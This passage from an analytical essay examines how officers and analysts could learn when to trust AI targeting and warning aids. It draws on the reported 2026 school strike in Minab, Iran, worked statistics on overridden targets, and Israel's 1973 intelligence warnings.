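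AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime. In the reasoning quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had gone astray. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the building and had recklessly failed to verify what it was. It also cited civil society groups that thought the most likely explanation was outdated intelligence, among other failures of verification.

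Press accounts of the American inquiry agree that the strike relied on old intelligence. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers drew up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

The public evidence does not establish what part AI played in the school strike. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor mentions media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike. But officials told the New York Times that they had examined this possibility and thought new technology was unlikely to be a cause (*U.S. at fault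 in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, carried by the Oman Observer). The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view.

The officials may well be right, but outsiders can't check an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) had noted in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that an aid's precise role in a particular use of force is hard to identify without privileged access. It remains unclear whether Maven proposed the school, moved it up a list, or only displayed coordinates that officers had produced without it. There would have been an AI recommendation to accept or override only in the first two cases.

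### What the officers could have learned

The people approving strikes do seem to have had a valid cue. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on some targets, including the school, was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". If this is correct, the warnings might have helped predict which targets were wrong. To learn how much weight to give them, the people approving strikes would have needed to know how often targets with a warning turned out to be mistakes, compared with targets without one.

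They were unlikely to find out. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it, while other commanders were still launching strikes. An American official explained the missing third phase differently, saying the investigation was meant to replace it because people unconnected with the strike had to examine what went wrong. The official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years. The official's explanation is a fair reason to keep an investigation independent, but a weaker reason for not telling the officers who approved the next strikes to take the warnings about old data seriously.

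Even the first two phases took a week. At their average rate for the rest of the month, American and Israeli forces would have struck about 2,500 more targets before the results came in.

Assessors may also have reasons to keep quiet. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. Cohen writes that this outraged the White House and that the agency's director later lost his job. Counts of targets struck are much safer to report and arrive promptly, but they only show that a headquarters is busy. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine made the decision.

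### Four explanations for a bad strike

Even a prompt and honest report that a strike hit the wrong people would not explain why it happened. Suppose software identifies a building as a command post and recommends striking it, an officer approves, and the strike kills a family. There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response next time.

| Explanation | Evidence that would show it | What the officer should learn |
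|---|---|---|
| The intelligence was old or false | The data the software used, with dates and sources | Check the source before accepting |
| The weapon missed | The point of impact compared with the aim point | Nothing about when to rely on the AI |
| The target moved | Pictures from the minutes before impact | Look again just before firing |
| The AI misread good data | The same model run again on the same data, beside an independent analyst's reading | Which kinds of case the AI misreads |

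The officer may also have misread a correct display, as the Vincennes crew did. Several explanations can be true at once, so investigators need a record of each step. Amnesty International similarly wants investigators to consider how AI may have been used at Minab in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and taking precautions.

The UN mission ruled out a miss at Minab, and the target had not moved that morning. The building had stopped being part of a naval base years before, so old intelligence is the best-supported explanation. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019 in a note that went unseen. If Maven did repeat the old entry, its recommendation was wrong and an officer should have rejected it, but a better model reading the same entry might have done no better. The right lesson for the officer would then be to distrust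 old entries, because distrusting AI in general would mean overriding a lot of good advice.

An AI can also perform its task correctly and still contribute to a bad strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

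Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if the survivor's account is true, the inference that it was a threat was wrong, whoever made it. Someone reading a log of only the detection would count the case as a success for the software, and someone relying on the military's first review would count the strike as a success too.

### The 150 missing results

Better damage reports would improve feedback on the targets an officer accepts. The officer would still get no feedback on rejected targets, because without a strike there is no damage to assess.

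Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations to strike. A recommendation is right if the target is really a military one. The officer accepts 850, and later reports show that 800 of these were right. The officer overrides the other 150 and never learns what they were. Two very different histories fit this record:

| | 100 overridden targets were real | 50 overridden targets were real |
|---|---|---|
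| Visible record | 800 right out of 850 | 800 right out of 850 |
| AI's true accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| Right advice overridden | 100 of 900 (11%) | 50 of 850 (6%) |
| Officer's correct decisions | 850 | 900 |
| Correct decisions if the officer had accepted everything | 900 | 850 |

Overriding led to 50 fewer correct decisions in the first history and 50 more in the second. If *x* of the 150 overridden targets were real, the gain from overriding is (150 − *x*) − *x*, or 150 − 2*x*. Overriding helps if *x* is below 75 and hurts if it is above, and the visible record does not show which.

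Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), more than two decades before Hogarth wrote about wicked environments. In their analysis, a hiring manager's success rate depends on the manager's skill, how many of the candidates were good, and how many the manager hired. A manager with little skill can therefore have an excellent record when most candidates are good, and become very confident because of it.

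The officer's 94% record is open to the same doubt. If 141 of the 150 overridden targets were real, the AI was right on 94% of those too. The officer could have done equally well by choosing at random which targets to override.

Einhorn and Hogarth added that a decision can change the result used to judge it, as the typhoid physician's did. After a strike, assessors may count dead men as fighters because they were at the target. Armed men may arrive to dig out survivors, and drone footage of them will seem to confirm that the building was military. Conversely, a correct warning can look wrong if it leads the enemy to call off the attack. If 40 of the officer's 800 successes were strikes wrongly counted in this way, the true success rate among accepted targets would be 89%, and both the officer and the AI would look better than they were.

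The break-even point is 75 when a wrong strike and a spared target are equally bad. If a wrong strike is six times as bad, overriding helps as long as fewer than about 129 of the 150 targets were real. Overriding would then have been worthwhile in both histories in the table, but not if the officer had been overriding at random. A commander who cares a great deal about civilian deaths can therefore get by with knowing less about the rejected targets, but still needs to know something about them.

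### Reviewing rejected targets

A headquarters could remedy this by finding out what some of the 150 rejected targets were. A bank can check whether it turns away good borrowers by lending to a few rejected applicants and seeing who repays. A headquarters can't bomb rejected targets to see what was there, but it can keep watching them. Analysts could take a random sample, collect pictures and other intelligence over the following weeks, and judge whether each site was military on the day of the decision.

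The sample need not be large to settle a clear case. Suppose analysts review 30 of the 150 and find that 20 were real targets, or 67%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 30) × √(120 / 149) ≈ 0.15.

The last square root makes the margin slightly smaller because the sample is a fifth of the rejected targets. The true share is then probably between 52% and 82%, or 77 to 123 real targets out of 150. If all mistakes count equally, overriding was doing harm. If the sample had shown 60%, the range would have included the break-even point, and analysts would have needed to review nearly twice as many targets.

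The headquarters has to choose the cases it reviews at random. If it reviewed a decision only when a spared site later fired a missile, it would collect only examples of wrong overrides, which would push its officers towards accepting every recommendation. The reviewers should also not know what the AI recommended or how confident it was, or they may side with it.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem than sample size. If the analysts found 13 real targets and 7 civilian sites but could not decide about the other 10, the share of real targets could be anywhere from 43% to 77%. The unclear sites are unlikely to be typical, since an officer may have rejected them for being hard to read. Unlike exercise control, analysts in a war can't look up the answer, and they may be using the same pictures that misled the AI.

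Reviews would also take analysts away from current targets, which helps to explain why a busy headquarters might never do them. Even 30 reviews for every 1,000 recommendations would mean 30 careful investigations a day at the rate of the first day in Iran, so a headquarters might have to do fewer and combine them over several weeks. The results would take longer to arrive, but officers could at least learn whether their overrides were helping.

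### Running the aid silently

Another remedy is to run the software without showing its advice to the people who choose the targets. For each real case, the system logs what it would have recommended and what they decided, so the AI could not have influenced their judgment. Hospitals and companies often test new software this way before relying on it.

Suppose that staff and a silent AI aid each judge the same 1,000 sites. They agree on 850 and disagree on 150. In 60 of the disagreements, the staff think the site is military and the AI does not. In the other 90, the AI thinks the site is military and the staff do not. If the staff strike the 60, they will get damage reports on targets that the AI would have rejected. Officers who followed the AI's advice would never get those reports. But the 90 sites that only the AI judged to be military will not be struck, so their results will still be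 missing. Silent running therefore also needs a random review of those 90.

While it is under way, it also can't teach anybody when to rely on the AI, because nobody sees the advice. Afterwards, trainers could use the log to show officers the cases as they looked at the time, ask them to accept or override the AI's recommendation, and then reveal what the reviewers had established. Officers would get feedback on real targets promptly after each practice decision, though months after the event. The practice would still match the next operation only if the model and the enemy's behaviour had not changed much.

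If an aid works well, keeping it silent during a trial can be hard to defend. Semafor reports that satellite pictures of the Minab site showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software that compared old and new pictures might have flagged these changes, and few people would want it to record them without alerting anyone while a strike went ahead. A sensible trial would let the aid interrupt when it detected signs of a school or hospital, and would record those cases separately.

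The greater obstacle may be the number of targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional human process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. If staff could judge only 100 recommendations a year without the software's help, they would check the equivalent of two days of its output. They would have to draw those 100 at random from the whole year, because any they chose themselves would probably be the easy ones.

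## Israel's two alerts of 1973: a warning that could not be scored

Analysts can keep watching a building that nobody bombed and may eventually learn what it was, but they have much less to watch when an attack never comes. Israel's leaders faced this problem in 1973, with no AI to advise them. In the spring they prepared for an Egyptian attack, although the head of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, thought one unlikely, and none came. On 5 October Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

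### What Israel knew and what it did

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, kept threatening to fight for Sinai. Israel could not afford a large standing army, so it relied on reservists and on getting enough warning to call them up. Oren (2022) explains in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that this reliance made false alarms very costly and complacency dangerous.

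Zeira's low estimates rested on a theory that Israelis came to call the "concept" (Oren, 2023, *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*). According to this theory, Egypt and Syria would not attack without each other, and Egypt would wait until it had weapons that could hit Israeli cities, because otherwise Israel could bomb Egypt's interior freely. The theory was based on intelligence from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, who was spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Marwan also supplied some of the warnings that contradicted it.

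An earlier warning came in November 1972, when, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira put the chance of an attempt to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero". The ceasefire held, and later reports said that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

In April 1973 Marwan and others warned of an attack in May. At a meeting on 18 April, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, predicted that war would come sooner or later (Kipnis 2023, *The October 1973 War*). Six days later Zeira told the government that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May, according to *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, a study of the minutes by the Israeli research institute INSS. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army anyway, in an alert known as Blue-White,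 but no attack came in May.

The signs were much stronger in the autumn. By 25 September, foreign intelligence sources had given Israel 11 warnings of war that month, and King Hussein of Jordan came in secret to deliver another (*How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country*, 2025). Convoys began reaching the canal every night, but Egypt had announced an exercise there, so they had an innocent explanation. On 5 October, Zeira told the General Staff that the odds of a coordinated attack were "lower than low" (*Mossad head warned*, The Times of Israel). Elazar still put the regular army on high alert (Even, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, 2019), but Israel called up no reservists (Center for Israel Education, 2014).

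At 3:50 the next morning, Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that Marwan had told the head of the Mossad to expect an attack that day. According to the Israel State Archives, estimates jumped from "low probability" to near certainty. The army began calling up its reserves, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More than 2,000 Israelis died in the war.

### What the quiet spring seemed to teach

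*How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* says that insiders praised Zeira after May as the one general who had kept his cool, and that Dayan and Elazar would not readily challenge him from then on. In July, Dayan told senior security officials that a planned, total war was not coming soon.

Other people drew more cautious lessons. At the April meeting, Meir said that earlier warnings had proved false but that the government still had to know war was possible. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), an article based on government and military records, says that the spring discussions ended with an order to the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. It adds that Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had reached Egypt in April, which met the concept's condition for an Egyptian attack. The concept should therefore have been in doubt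 before May, but the quiet month seems to have restored people's faith in it.

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed much of it on this theory. Its partial report of April 1974 found that military intelligence had adhered slavishly to it, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. Its finding concerned October 1973, but the same theory had apparently passed a test that spring.

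Oren thinks the Commission blamed the wrong assumption. In his account, Israel's leaders set aside the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war, but did not call up the reserves because they trusted the regular army to stop any invasion. If so, Zeira's reputation mattered less than it seems. But the leaders began mobilising within hours of Marwan's final warning, so a higher estimate of the danger evidently did affect their decision.

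### Three explanations for a quiet May

Historians still disagree about why Egypt did not attack in the spring. Each explanation implies a different judgment of Zeira and a different lesson about whom to believe next time.

| Explanation | Why no attack came | Was Zeira right? | What Israel should have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Sadat did not intend to attack in May | Yes | Give such warnings less weight |
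| Attack deterred | Sadat saw that Israel was ready | Only because Israel ignored his advice | Take the next warning just as seriously |
| Attack postponed | Sadat delayed for reasons of his own | About May, but not about Egypt's intentions | Expect the attack later |

Kipnis supports the first explanation. He finds no real Egyptian preparations for war in May. He thinks the warning reflected Sadat's wish to pressure Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, who was handling secret talks with Egypt.

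*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* sets out to refute what it describes as the commonly accepted story of deterrence. It argues that Israel's leaders did not consider war imminent in the spring, and that they mobilised reservists for the Independence Day parade. This is good evidence against deterrence, since mobilising for a parade is unlikely to stop an invasion. It is weaker evidence of a false alarm, because that depends on what Sadat intended, and Israeli minutes record only what Israelis believed. The article also draws on Egyptian memoirs, which bear more directly on Sadat's intentions.

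The best evidence for deterrence in May comes from October. Marwan suggested that news reports proving Israel knew the plan might still stop the war, according to the telegram that reported his final warning (translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*). Sadat's plans could apparently change if Israel looked ready, but that does not show that they changed in May.

Those who believe Sadat postponed his attack disagree about why. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* says that he meant to attack in May but waited because his ally, President Hafez Assad of Syria, needed time to absorb new Soviet weapons. Kissinger took credit for getting the Soviet Union to delay Sadat until after a summit in June. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a book chapter on Egypt's war planning, says instead that the October timing had already been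 settled.

Deterrence looks like the weakest of the three explanations. The choice between the other two depends mostly on when Sadat decided to fight. Kipnis thinks Sadat concluded that war was his only option after diplomacy stalled in May and June, while the postponement accounts put the decision earlier. Sadat could also have threatened war in May while planning one for later in the year. Even these tentative conclusions required archives and memoirs. In the summer of 1973, Dayan and Elazar knew only that a month had passed without an attack, as would be expected under all three explanations.

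### Why a quiet month proves so little

Acting on a warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Marwan put the chance of an attack on 6 October at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind at the last moment. If Israel had broadcast the plan that night and Sadat had called off the attack, an excellent warning would have looked like the third false alarm in a year. Oren points out that Sadat could then have mocked the Israelis as prone to panic and waited for another opportunity.

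Major attacks are also rare, so a forecaster can easily build a good record by predicting that none will come. Egypt and Israel agreed a ceasefire in August 1970. Someone who predicted at the start of every month from September 1970 to October 1973 that Egypt would not go to war would have been right 37 times out of 38. An excellent analyst would also have been right in the first 37 months, so their records could have differed only in the last.

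Many forecasts are too vague to score. Dayan's "near future" had no end date, and he allowed that Egyptian units might open fire along the canal, so people could have argued over whether a day of heavy shelling proved him wrong. If Zeira's "very small" meant 5%, attacks should follow one in 20 such forecasts, so even one clear attack cannot show that 5% was too low.

A quiet month is also weak evidence about whether it was right to prepare. If being surprised would do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary call-up, and a call-up would prevent all of that harm, preparing makes sense whenever the chance of attack is above 2%. So Dayan and Elazar may have been right to prepare for an attack in May even if Zeira was right that one was unlikely.

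An analyst working with an AI would have the same difficulty. Suppose an AI gives 20 warnings of attack over several years. The enemy really intends to attack in ten cases, and is bluffing or holding an exercise in the rest. It calls off eight of the ten real attacks if it sees troops preparing. If the analyst accepts every warning and the troops prepare each time, only two attacks follow, and the AI appears to have been right 10% of the time. If the analyst overrides every warning, ten attacks follow, and the same AI appears to have been right 50% of the time. The analyst who accepts the warnings sees 18 apparent false alarms, but eight of them were attacks that the warnings helped to prevent. That analyst may reasonably start to override the AI, and the next quiet month will seem to confirm the decision, even if the enemy has only postponed its attack. Accepting a correct warning can therefore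 make it look false, which is a different problem from the one with air strikes, where selective feedback hid the results of overrides.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Other intelligence forecasts are much easier to check. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,943 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa to which Canadian government analysts had given numerical probabilities. About 80% had a clear outcome. After a few further exclusions, they scored 1,514, and 94% of these fell on the right side of 50%.

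Choosing the more common outcome every time would have scored only about 60%. This comparison slightly favors the analysts, because some forecasts were that something would not happen, and always predicting no change might have scored higher than 60%. Still, 94% is far better than one would expect from Shanteau, who placed intelligence analysts among the experts who perform poorly.

These forecasts were easier to score than the warnings of 1973. Each had a deadline, either stated or clear from the report, and Canada was mostly an onlooker, so its own decisions probably seldom changed the result. Mandel and Barnes also left out explanations of past or current events and forecasts that depended on something else happening first. One of their examples gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Its outcome would be clear enough,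 but six months of peace would be as weak a test of that analyst's judgment as the absence of war in May 1973 was of Zeira's. The Canadian record is informative because it covers so many forecasts, including many of events that did occur.

Intelligence staff could use AI for both sorts of task:

| AI-assisted task | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will win a foreign election | The Canadian forecasts | The result is public and has a date |
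| Predicting whether a foreign brigade will leave its base this week | The Canadian forecasts | Satellite pictures can show it, and there are many cases |
| Warning of a surprise attack | 1973 | Attacks are rare, and an alert may prevent one |
| Warning of a plot against an embassy | 1973 | Extra guards may make the plotters give up |
| Explaining why an enemy has massed its troops | 1973 | Only its leaders know, and they may change their minds |

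The second task would become more like the 1973 case if the brigade's commander could see the other side reacting to the prediction. Trust in an AI may carry over from the first two tasks to the others, as it did to some extent between unrelated tasks in the laboratory.

Analysts can still check parts of a warning, whether or not war follows. Marwan's telegram said that the Egyptian plan called for warships to leave for Tobruk in Libya 36 hours before the attack, and for airliners to fly to Libya 24 hours before it. Several destroyers had already arrived, and airliners had left London and Munich without their passengers. If an AI listed predictions like these with each warning, its users could gradually learn how well it detects military preparations. They would learn less about how well it judges intentions, because an enemy can also move ships and aircraft for an exercise or a bluff.
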